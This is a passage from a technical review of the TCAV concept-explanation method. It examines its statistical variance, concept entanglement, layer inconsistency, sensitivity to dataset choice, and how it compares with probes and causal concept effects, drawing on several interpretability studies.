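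Some evidence suggests that false alarms of this kind are common. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) tested concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them and counted every significant result as a false positive. In the worst case, a texture concept and the class "great white shark", the false positive rate for TCAV was 100% with the t-test and 60% with a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from shuffled labels. For the paper's own variant, RCAV, the rates were 93% and 13%, so the choice of test mattered at least as much as the choice of method. These rates are correct only if the network does not use texture to recognise sharks, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

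*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) tested TCAV on control classifiers for which the right concept was known. Under a rule set before the run, a pass required the right concept to have the highest mean TCAV score, and this score to differ significantly from those of random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. TCAV identified fewer of the right concepts than a simple regression of the classifier's logit on the concepts, which ranked the right one first for all 28 controls. Neither result is fully independent of how the controls were made, because the concept examples for TCAV came from the same automatic labels as the controls, and for 12 of the controls the regression's inputs had also defined the right answer.

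Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a direction reliably raises or lowers a logit. A CAV for "striped" that also represents another property will pass because of that property, and repeating the test will not reveal this. Some people may also run too few repetitions. The example in the instructions for the code that Kim and colleagues released uses two random experiments, which is enough to check that the software works but far too few for a test.

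### How much the score varies between runs

A CAV becomes more stable as the number of random examples, N, grows. Wenkmann and Garreau measure a CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws of the random examples. For logistic regression with a fixed set of concept examples, they prove under mild conditions that this variance falls in proportion to 1/N. They derive similar results for support vector machines and for the difference of means. The sensitivity for any one input is the dot product of a fixed gradient and the CAV, so its variance falls at the same rate.

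The score need not behave this way, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. In the first example above, suppose the fourth input's true sensitivity is 0 instead of 0.02. However precise the CAV becomes, the estimate for this input will be positive about half the time and negative otherwise. The score will therefore keep switching between 0.8 and 0.6, and its standard deviation will stay at 0.1. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points.

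If an input's sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, the sign of its estimate will eventually become consistent across runs, but this may take very many random examples. For example, if the true sensitivity is 0.02 and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the sign will be wrong in about a third of runs. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.005 makes a wrong sign very rare, but takes 100 times as many random examples.

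Experiments tested the theory on images, tables of census data, film reviews and models that combine images with text. Each experiment computed 50 CAVs for each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and the whole process was repeated ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in every setting. In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score either stayed about the same or fell at first and then levelled off.

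How much this matters varies from case to case. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves to their measurements, and the level at which each curve flattens out gives the variation that more examples would not remove. For stripes and similar patterns in an early layer of ResNet-50, with logistic regression, this variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04, too small to change most conclusions. It is about 0.15 for types of adjective in a classifier of film reviews. For "male" in a small network that predicts income, with a support vector machine, it is about 0.31, so the concept could easily appear to help in one run and hurt in the next.

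With the difference of means, the fitted curve for the film reviews levels off at practically zero. The plateau therefore depends on how the analyst computes the CAV as well as on which inputs are borderline. Aslam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own comparison. For skin lesions in ResNet-50, the average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.27 with a support vector machine to 0.11 with the difference of means. A support vector machine's boundary depends on the few examples closest to it, which change with every random sample, whereas a mean depends on all the examples.

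Based on their results, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as practical when the direction itself is needed, for example to steer a model. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of one run divided by the number of runs. They confirmed this pattern by splitting 2,000 random images into different numbers of groups.

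Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second piece of advice. Splitting the examples makes each CAV noisier, and noisier CAVs give the wrong sign more often, which moves the average towards 0.5. For example, if an input's true sensitivity is positive and a CAV made from all the examples estimates it with an error half as large as the sensitivity, the sign is right about 98% of the time. Splitting the examples into four groups doubles the error of each CAV, so each gets the sign right only 84% of the time. The expected score drops from 0.98 to 0.84, and its standard deviation rises from 0.15 to 0.18 despite the averaging. If the true sensitivity is zero, however, averaging four runs halves the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice therefore works well for inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, but it can make the score less accurate when the sensitivity is clearly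 positive or negative.

As an alternative, Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. They make one CAV from all the examples, estimate the error in each input's sensitivity and divide the sensitivity by its error. They use the normal distribution to convert this ratio into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, then average these probabilities over the class. If every error in the two examples above were 0.05, the first concept's score would change from 0.8 to 0.76 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.64. The second concept would no longer appear to oppose the class, because its three tiny negative values would each contribute a probability near 0.5 instead of 0.

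This is better for deciding whether a concept pushes in one direction, but it still doesn't measure the size of the effect, since sensitivities of 4.0 and 0.8 both count as practically certain. The conversion also assumes normally distributed errors and needs a good estimate of how much the CAV varies.

### Stripes, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They made CAVs for colours, textures, objects, gender and race. They computed TCAV scores at all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3, and reported only the scores that passed the significance test.

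Many of the results were as expected. "Red" scored high for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but it failed the test. Wherever the zebra CAVs passed, "striped" was the most important texture. With 30 pictures per concept, "arms" was more important for dumbbells than the other concepts tried. This matched an earlier finding that images generated to activate a "dumbbell" unit tended to include an arm holding the weight.

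Other results pointed to biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. The influence of race grew stronger in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already had an influence in earlier layers.

Nobody knows for certain what either network relies on, so these results show mainly that the scores are plausible. The agreement about stripes and zebras would look just as reassuring if the method tended to pick out whatever people associate with a class. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* similarly notes, about a related result, that it remains open whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras. The finding about aprons is more informative in one respect, because it is a claim about the model that a developer could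 test on pictures of men in aprons.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. They altered an image of random noise and a photograph of something other than a zebra until the network classified both as zebras. The scores for "striped" were distributed differently from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that a record of the usual scores for each class could help to flag such inputs, but that this may not be enough for a defence. They used only a simple, one-step attack that was not designed to imitate the usual scores.

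### Captioned images with a known answer

The strongest experiment in the 2018 paper used networks for which the researchers could estimate the right answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each picture. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object. In the others, a random word replaced the correct one with a fixed probability, such as 30%. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of this noise.

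A network trained on such data can classify by the object, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues removed the captions and measured the accuracy again. If it stayed high, the network could rely on the object, and if it fell, the network had depended on the caption. They made one CAV from each class's pictures and another from captioned images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

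The scores followed the accuracies closely. For cabs, all four networks were accurate without captions and had high scores for the image concept. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the object and others on the caption. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept both rose.

This test is better evidence than the results for zebras and aprons, because the comparison does not depend on what people find plausible. But it is small, with four networks, a few classes and two concepts that are easy to tell apart. The accuracy test also shows what a network can do without captions, which is not quite the same as what it does when captions are present.

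A similar experiment in *Cause and Effect* (2021) had a less favourable result. It used an AlexNet image classifier trained on captioned pictures in which the caption "cat" and the class "dog" were inconsistent by design, so a "cat" caption should have lowered the "dog" output. At the fifth layer, however, the sensitivity of the "dog" output to the "cat" caption was positive for every picture tested, giving a TCAV score of 1, the maximum. A nonlinear concept classifier gave similar results. The CAV may have partly represented something that "cat" and "dog" captions share, or a tiny step along the CAV may not have the same effect as a real change of caption.

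### What the human study tested

Kim and colleagues used the captioned pictures again to find out what people learn from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw results from either the network trained with only correct captions or the one trained with only random captions. When classifying cabs, both networks relied much more on the object than on the caption.

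Each participant did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the model on ten-point scales and how confident they were on a five-point scale. The study used 60 pictures and 120 maps.

The maps correctly conveyed which concept was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the object and the caption or thought the wrong one mattered more. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not, so a user who had both would not have known which to trust.

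These 50 people judged saliency maps and never saw any output from TCAV. The paper contrasts their ratings for cabs with TCAV scores computed from the same networks, and those scores did identify the right concept. But this compares people's reading of one kind of explanation with the raw numbers of another. The study gives good reason to doubt that people can read this kind of information off saliency maps, but no evidence about how well they would understand TCAV. Testing that would have required a second group to answer the same questions using the TCAV scores.

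The comparison also favours TCAV because the researchers had already chosen the object and the caption as the two candidates and made a CAV for each. The participants knew the candidates too, because the questions named them, but they had to judge from maps that do not separate concepts. Someone who did not suspect the captions would not have made a CAV for them, but a map might still have drawn attention to that part of the picture.

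### Diabetic retinopathy

The last experiment used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness if untreated. Doctors grade it by visible signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues made CAVs for several of these signs and discussed the results with one medical expert.

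For level 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For level 1, the results partly disagreed with medical practice, because a category of aneurysms more typical of level 2 had a relatively high score. The model also often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and confusion about these aneurysms could explain the mistake. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

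This is close to what the argument for alignment requires, because an explanation in an expert's own terms revealed a possible fault and suggested a remedy. But Kim and colleagues did not test the remedy by reducing the influence of these aneurysms and checking whether the grading improved, so the link between the high score and the errors remains a hypothesis. A positive score for level 1 does not by itself explain why the model moved some cases up to level 2, because the same aneurysms may have raised the logit for level 2 by more.

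## Whether the direction means what its label says

A CAV can represent more than the concept it is named after. For example, the "CEO" CAV ranked pinstripes first. The third claim in the argument for alignment, that a direction represents the concept it is labelled with, therefore needs its own checks. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied three ways this claim can fail: a CAV may also represent a second concept, CAVs for one concept may disagree between layers, and a CAV may depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

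The researchers generated the pictures with a program so that they would know the right answers in advance. Each picture in this dataset, called Elements, contains several objects that vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. The researchers defined classes by combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", so an accurate network almost has to detect those properties. They also controlled which properties appeared together in the training data.

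### Two concepts in one direction

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if all the examples of that concept lie further along the CAV than the pictures without it. In practice, they test for this with the cosine similarity between two CAVs, which is 1 if the CAVs point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely in training, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When every red object was a triangle, but triangles could also be other colours, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often pointed partly in opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

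This affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". When the properties were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When only triangles were red, "red" scored high as well. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so the researchers thought the network was unlikely to have used colour.

A concept can get the maximum TCAV score even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose one activation is 1 when a picture contains a triangle, another is 1 when it contains something red, and both are otherwise 0. The logit increases with the triangle activation and doesn't depend on the red one. Every red picture contains a triangle, while half of the comparison pictures contain a triangle and a fifth contain something red. The difference between the mean activations of the two sets is then (0.5, 0.8). A step in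 this direction raises the triangle activation, so the sensitivity is positive for every picture and "red" gets a TCAV score of 1.

Correct answers on striped triangles don't quite prove that this happened in the experiment. If only triangles are red, red could add to the logit without ever causing a mistake. Testing the network on striped red squares would distinguish between the two explanations.

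The simplest remedy is a better comparison set. In the calculation, comparing red triangles with triangles of other colours gives a difference of (0, 1), and the score for "red" falls to 0. For shortcuts, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends taking all the pictures for a CAV from the same class. If timestamps are common on melanoma pictures and rare elsewhere, a "timestamp" CAV made from mixed pictures will partly point towards melanoma. Comparing melanoma pictures with and without timestamps avoids this, but requires pictures in which the two concepts occur separately.

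Entanglement also occurs in language models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes directions for 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B. The direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm, compared with a median of 0.163 for all the other concepts. The gap between each direction and its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so warmth and empathy had distinct directions. But these were only about 19 degrees apart, so a monitor for one would mostly respond to the other too.

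Angles are only indirect evidence of what a direction represents. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) proposes two more direct measures. Purity is the error rate of a classifier that tries to predict a second concept from the part of the activations that represents the first. Interference is how much erasing that part damages the second concept. A well-separated concept has high purity and low interference.

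### Making correlated directions perpendicular

If better examples are not available, one can adjust the CAVs afterwards. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men in these pictures, so their CAVs point in similar directions. The researchers compute all the CAVs together and minimise

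L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV is the error that defines pattern CAVs. Each row of the matrix C is a CAV scaled to length one, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is what CCᵀ would be if all the CAVs were perpendicular. Two CAVs with a similarity of 0.8 add 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 to the penalty, because each pair appears twice in CCᵀ. α sets the weight of the penalty.

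In both VGG16 and ResNet18, the CAVs became perpendicular or nearly so, and on average they still separated pictures with and without each concept almost as well as before. In VGG16, separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". When α was very large, the CAVs were perpendicular but no longer detected their concepts well.

The researchers then added the "necktie" CAV to the internal code of an image generator. The original CAV added a necktie, but also a moustache and glasses. The adjusted CAV added the necktie with much less effect on the face.

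In a quantitative test, they also put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the timestamp. Removing the original "timestamp" CAV from its activations helped slightly on pictures with timestamps but greatly reduced accuracy on clean pictures, because it removed other information too. Removing the adjusted CAV gave good results on both kinds of pictures.

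Separating the timestamp from the box is clearly right, because the researchers created the correlation. But "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also have similar CAVs in CelebA, and these concepts really are related, since a smile lifts the cheeks and often parts the lips.

Suppose that smiling shifts two activations by (0.8, 0.6), opening the mouth shifts them by (1, 0), and an output has gradient (1, −0.5). The sensitivity to smiling is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If we keep the mouth CAV fixed and make the smile CAV perpendicular to it, the smile CAV becomes (0, 1) and the sensitivity becomes −0.5. The original CAV gives the effect of a smile as smiles usually occur, while the adjusted one gives the effect of a smile with the mouth held still. The second effect is reasonable to ask about, but it isn't what most people mean by "smiling". The original CAV is therefore the better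 choice for an analyst who wants to know how a network treats people who smile.

Erogullari and colleagues let the user weaken or strengthen the penalty for chosen pairs of concepts, so she could exempt smiles and open mouths. However, she has to decide which correlations are accidental, and she can't determine this from detection accuracy. A "necktie" direction that also responds to beards can detect neckties well in CelebA, because both are signs of a man, but it may do worse when there is no beard. For some correlations, it is unclear even in principle whether they are accidental. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that sentiment and toxicity may be inherently entangled, since toxic text usually expresses negative sentiment.

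Even perpendicular directions can affect the same outputs, because later layers may mix them again. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two small language models and synthetic sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. It used features from sparse autoencoders instead of CAVs. When two features were changed at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interact. Yet changing a single feature often affected several unrelated concepts. More encouragingly, linear probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5.

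*ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that fixes such as perpendicular CAVs each address only one symptom, and that any method that examines one concept at a time can flag a concept as important when it only correlates with one the network uses.

### Disagreement between layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, but people usually want to draw conclusions about the whole model. Let f be the part of the network that turns activations a at an earlier layer into activations at a later one, and let v₁ and v₂ be the CAVs for the same concept at these layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs consistent if

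f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. This is a very strict condition. Suppose the later layer has a single unit that computes max(0, a − 1), and v₁ adds 0.5 to a. If a is 2, the unit's output rises by 0.5, but if a is 0.2, it stays at zero, so no single v₂ is right for both inputs. The researchers prove that f must be linear, apart from a possible component that repeats exactly with each step of v₁, which they consider unlikely in practice. For "striped" in ResNet-50, even a v₂ optimised to match v₁ left some error, although ordinary CAVs matched better than random ones.

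For a very small step, the sensitivity along v₁ equals the sensitivity at the later layer along Jv₁, where J is the table of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. If v₂ points in a different direction from Jv₁, the two TCAV scores measure the effects of different changes, so they can disagree even if both are computed correctly.

In one Elements network, the CAVs for "cross" were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, but their TCAV scores for the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. In ResNet-50, "striped" raised the logits for tigers and leopards at the second-to-last layer tested, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it.

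Nicolson and colleagues measured how common this is by counting the layers at which a score was above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers with a score above that average. It is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for six classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50. Most results were fairly consistent, but 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ResNet-50 results were at 0.5 or below. A score from a single layer is therefore weak evidence about the model, and the researchers recommend testing several layers.

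He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, instead combine the CAVs from all layers into one vector and translate it back into a CAV for each layer. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, this cut the standard deviation of the scores across layers from 0.218 to 0.019. The method trains the combined vector to minimise this variation, so part of the reduction is by design. If a network does respond to a concept differently at different layers, the method will hide that difference. He and colleagues also judge the high scores for "dotted" to be spurious on grounds of plausibility, because dots seem irrelevant to zebras.

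### Where the concept appears

Many image networks arrange their activations in a grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture, so if all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV can represent "striped on the left". Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if pictures with the concept in one place always lie further along it than pictures with the concept in another.

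Their test puts the CAV's entries back into the layer's grid and computes the length of the part in each cell. A layer with 512 channels of 14 by 14 units gives 196 lengths, which can be shown as a small map. Cells with lengths near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score. CAVs made from red objects on the left of Elements pictures had their largest lengths on the left. CAVs made from ordinary examples gave even maps when many were averaged, though any single CAV could still favour one side.

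This dependence can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", Nicolson and colleagues made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. The left CAV had high scores, while the right CAV's scores often didn't differ significantly from random, which correctly showed that the network relied on position. When position shouldn't matter, the analyst can flip the example pictures at random so that the concept appears on all sides.

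### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied all three checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. They based the setup on an earlier skin-cancer study, which used CAVs but not TCAV. Experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, and the researchers themselves labelled rulers, dark corners and dark borders as possible shortcuts. They used 70 pictures per concept and 30 random comparison sets.

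When random skin pictures were used for comparison, the clinical CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings then often became the most similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had zero or negative similarity with every other CAV except the one for "irregular vascular structures", where the similarity was 0.11.

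The researchers suspect that the shared comparison set caused this. Both kinds of picture show vascular structures and the comparison set does not, so both CAVs may partly represent the presence of vascular structures. A similarity of 0.11 is small, and the low accuracy is a stronger reason for doubt. A relative CAV that compares regular with irregular structures directly would test the difference better.

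Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Many of the scores agreed across layers, and they looked much the same with either comparison set. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the network works somewhat like a dermatologist.

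The CAVs for the shortcuts were more accurate, at 80% to 90%. In the earlier layers, the map for "dark borders" was strongest along the top edge. Flipping the pictures barely changed the map but made the CAVs more accurate and gave significant scores at more layers. Even so, the scores suggested that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely at one layer and less likely at another, although the CAVs at the two layers were almost equally accurate. There was weak evidence that dark corners influenced the predictions.

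### Which collection the examples come from

Concept examples need not come from the model's training data, which Kim and colleagues count as an advantage, but the results depend on the dataset they come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one network, which sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, using examples from two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

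They made CAVs for 32 concepts from each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average area under the curve (the chance of ranking a picture with the concept above one without it) of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative. Random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions have an average similarity of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so the average for the CAV pairs was only about two standard deviations above that of random directions.

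Some of this disagreement may come from using filter CAVs, which also depend on the correlated noise in each collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the CAVs, not the TCAV scores, which may have agreed better. Other methods' results also changed with the collection. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used concept labels to predict the network's answers, the main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names single units gave 60 out of 123 units very different names with the two collections. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

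The pictures in the two collections differ in more than their labels. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. The researchers recommend choosing examples that resemble the training data. To measure how closely each collection does, they retrained the network's last layer on it to reproduce the network's predictions. The retrained layer reproduced them for 75.7% of pictures with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so neither collection is a close match.

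People can also manipulate concept explanations through the choice of concept examples, as Brown and Kvinge showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

### Concepts that are hard to recognise

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts used to explain a network's classifications are often no easier to detect than the classes themselves. If a network recognises bathrooms by first detecting toilets and bathtubs, those objects should be easier to detect than bathrooms. They measured detection by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the right pictures first, and adjusted it for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scenes that these concepts are used to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.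 Bathrooms scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in their explanation scored between 9.6% (screen doors) and 39.9% (toilets).

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That is too strong, because several unreliable cues can combine into a reliable one. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because every layer of the scene network was trained for its task, while the concept classifiers were linear and used features from a network trained for something else. However, using features from a scene network made no significant difference. A concept that is hard to detect is still a warning sign, because its CAV may represent something that accompanies the concept instead.

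People have trouble recognising concepts too. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and others saw example pictures for each class. People in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in a picture. The explanation turned their answers into scores for four classes, and they then guessed which class the model had predicted. The researchers had selected pictures for which perfect marking would give the right class.

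| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the class that scored highest, based on people's own markings, was correct. The advantage over example pictures is small and could be chance, since most groups had 25 people and results varied widely within each group. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts were preferred by 82% of people, and 64 concepts by 6%. The researchers recommend at most 32, but this limit reflects preferences more than performance, since recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, while the share of correct classes barely changed.

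### Checking a TCAV result

- Look at the concept examples and the comparison pictures. What else distinguishes them, and do they resemble the model's training data?
- Find the CAV's accuracy on new pictures. If it is close to chance, ignore the score, even if it makes sense.
- Look for scores from several layers, and draw no conclusion about the model if they point in different directions.
- Compare the CAV with those for concepts that often accompany it, and with its opposite. If the analyst made it perpendicular to other CAVs, find out which.
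- Check whether the concept tends to appear in one part of the example pictures.
- See whether examples from another source give the same result.
- Check how much the score varies when the random comparison pictures change.

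## Whether the model uses the concept or only encodes it

A CAV can pass all of these checks and still represent a concept the model does not use. The fourth claim in the argument for alignment is that the model uses the concept, but much of the evidence for this claim comes from methods that measure something weaker than use.

Take a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Doctors sometimes lay a ruler beside a lesion to record its size. In one large public collection, according to *ICON decomposition*, 260 of 25,331 photographs show a ruler, and rulers are somewhat more common beside melanomas, with a correlation of 0.18. An auditor who suspects that the network treats rulers as a sign of cancer could ask three different things:

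- Do the activations show whether the picture contains a ruler?
- Would the melanoma logit change if the activations moved along the direction for rulers?
- Would the logit change if someone put a ruler into the scene or took it away?

She can use a linear probe to find out what the activations contain, and TCAV to measure the effect of a tiny step along a direction in them. She has to change the picture to learn the effect of the ruler itself.

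Suppose two networks share a layer with two units. The first activation, a₁, measures how irregular the lesion's border is, and the second, a₂, is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 if not. One network computes the melanoma logit as 3a₁ and the other as 3a₁ + 0.5a₂. A probe for rulers is perfectly accurate on both, because it receives only the activations, which are the same. TCAV distinguishes the networks, since the sensitivity along (0, 1) is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. But suppose a real ruler also covers part of the border and lowers a₁ by 0.2. Adding a ruler then changes the second network's logit by −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, although the sensitivity is positive. It lowers the first network's logit by 0.6, although that network does not use a₂.

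### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's high accuracy may be due more to the probe than to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained another probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, this probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its selectivity would be 2 points, and the 97% would be weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

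The same check would work for rulers if the collection had several photographs of each lesion. The auditor would give each lesion a random label and test whether a probe could predict the label from new photographs of the same lesion. But even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether the model uses the information by removing it. In their method, amnesic probing, a researcher trains a linear probe for a property and subtracts from each activation vector its component along the probe's direction v, so that a becomes a − (a·v)v. She repeats this with new probes until none does better than guessing, then runs the rest of the model on the resulting vectors. Since removing any directions might change the output, she also removes the same number of random directions from another copy of the original vectors for comparison.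 According to the summary in *ICON decomposition*, removing a property often left the model's predictions unchanged, even though probes had been able to detect it.

An unchanged output is fairly good evidence that the model did not use the property at that layer, at least in any form a linear probe could find. A changed output is harder to interpret. If the direction for rulers also carries some information about melanoma, removing it will harm the classifier whether or not it uses rulers.

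### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined a measure of what happens when the concept itself changes. TCAV's first author, Been Kim, was one of them. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), an image I and a classifier's output f(I), the measure is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

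E stands for the average over images. The "do" marks an intervention, so do(C = 1) means putting the concept into every image and changing nothing else. Without the "do", C = 1 would select the images that already have the concept.

Suppose a classifier ignores rulers and gives every melanoma a probability of 0.9 and every harmless mole 0.1. Suppose also that 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler are melanomas, compared with 20% of those photographed without one. The average output is then 0.58 with a ruler and 0.26 without. The difference of 0.32 comes entirely from which lesions doctors chose to measure. Adding or erasing rulers would change no output, so the causal concept effect is 0.

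Goyal and colleagues compared this measure with TCAV on pictures of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. Because a program drew the bars, the researchers could recolour each one and compute the effect of colour exactly. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the network ignored colour and the effect was 0.00, but the TCAV score was 0.76. When the shares were 90% and 10%, a network trained on enough data still ignored colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

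In the 99% and 1% case, the network did rely on colour, with an effect of 0.58 and a TCAV score of 1.00. Goyal and colleagues also treat such gaps between effect and score as evidence against TCAV, but a TCAV score is a share of inputs, so it should be 1 if colour pushed every output in the same direction. Only the cases with no measured effect look like clear errors, and even in those, a dependence too small to show in two decimal places could have produced the score.

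In another experiment, the researchers pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, chosen because they are easy to confuse, and made it more common in one scene than the other. When they used scenes that were easy to tell apart, the classifiers learned to ignore the object, no matter how often it appeared in one of them. A correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the network has learned one.

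Most concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. On two tests with the bars, the true effects were 0.58 and 0.39, and their better version estimated 0.59 and 0.44. A version that starts from a real picture was much less accurate, with estimates of 0.30 and 0.04. They concede that a generator can learn the correlations it is supposed to remove. For example, if rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions in the training images, a generator used to add a ruler might also make the lesion look more malignant.

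### Counterfactual texts

With text, people can do the editing. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different, which gave 15,089 texts in all. "Excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster", with the rest left alone. If a model predicts star ratings, the difference between its outputs for the two versions is the effect of that change on that review. The researchers scored explanation methods by how accurately they predicted this effect.

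Most of the methods, including an adapted TCAV, did not beat a simple baseline. The baseline finds another review that already has the desired combination of qualities and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for that one. The test is difficult for TCAV because the adapted version computes one set of sensitivities for each review and concept, so it predicts the same effect whether the rewrite changes the description of the food from good to bad or just removes it.

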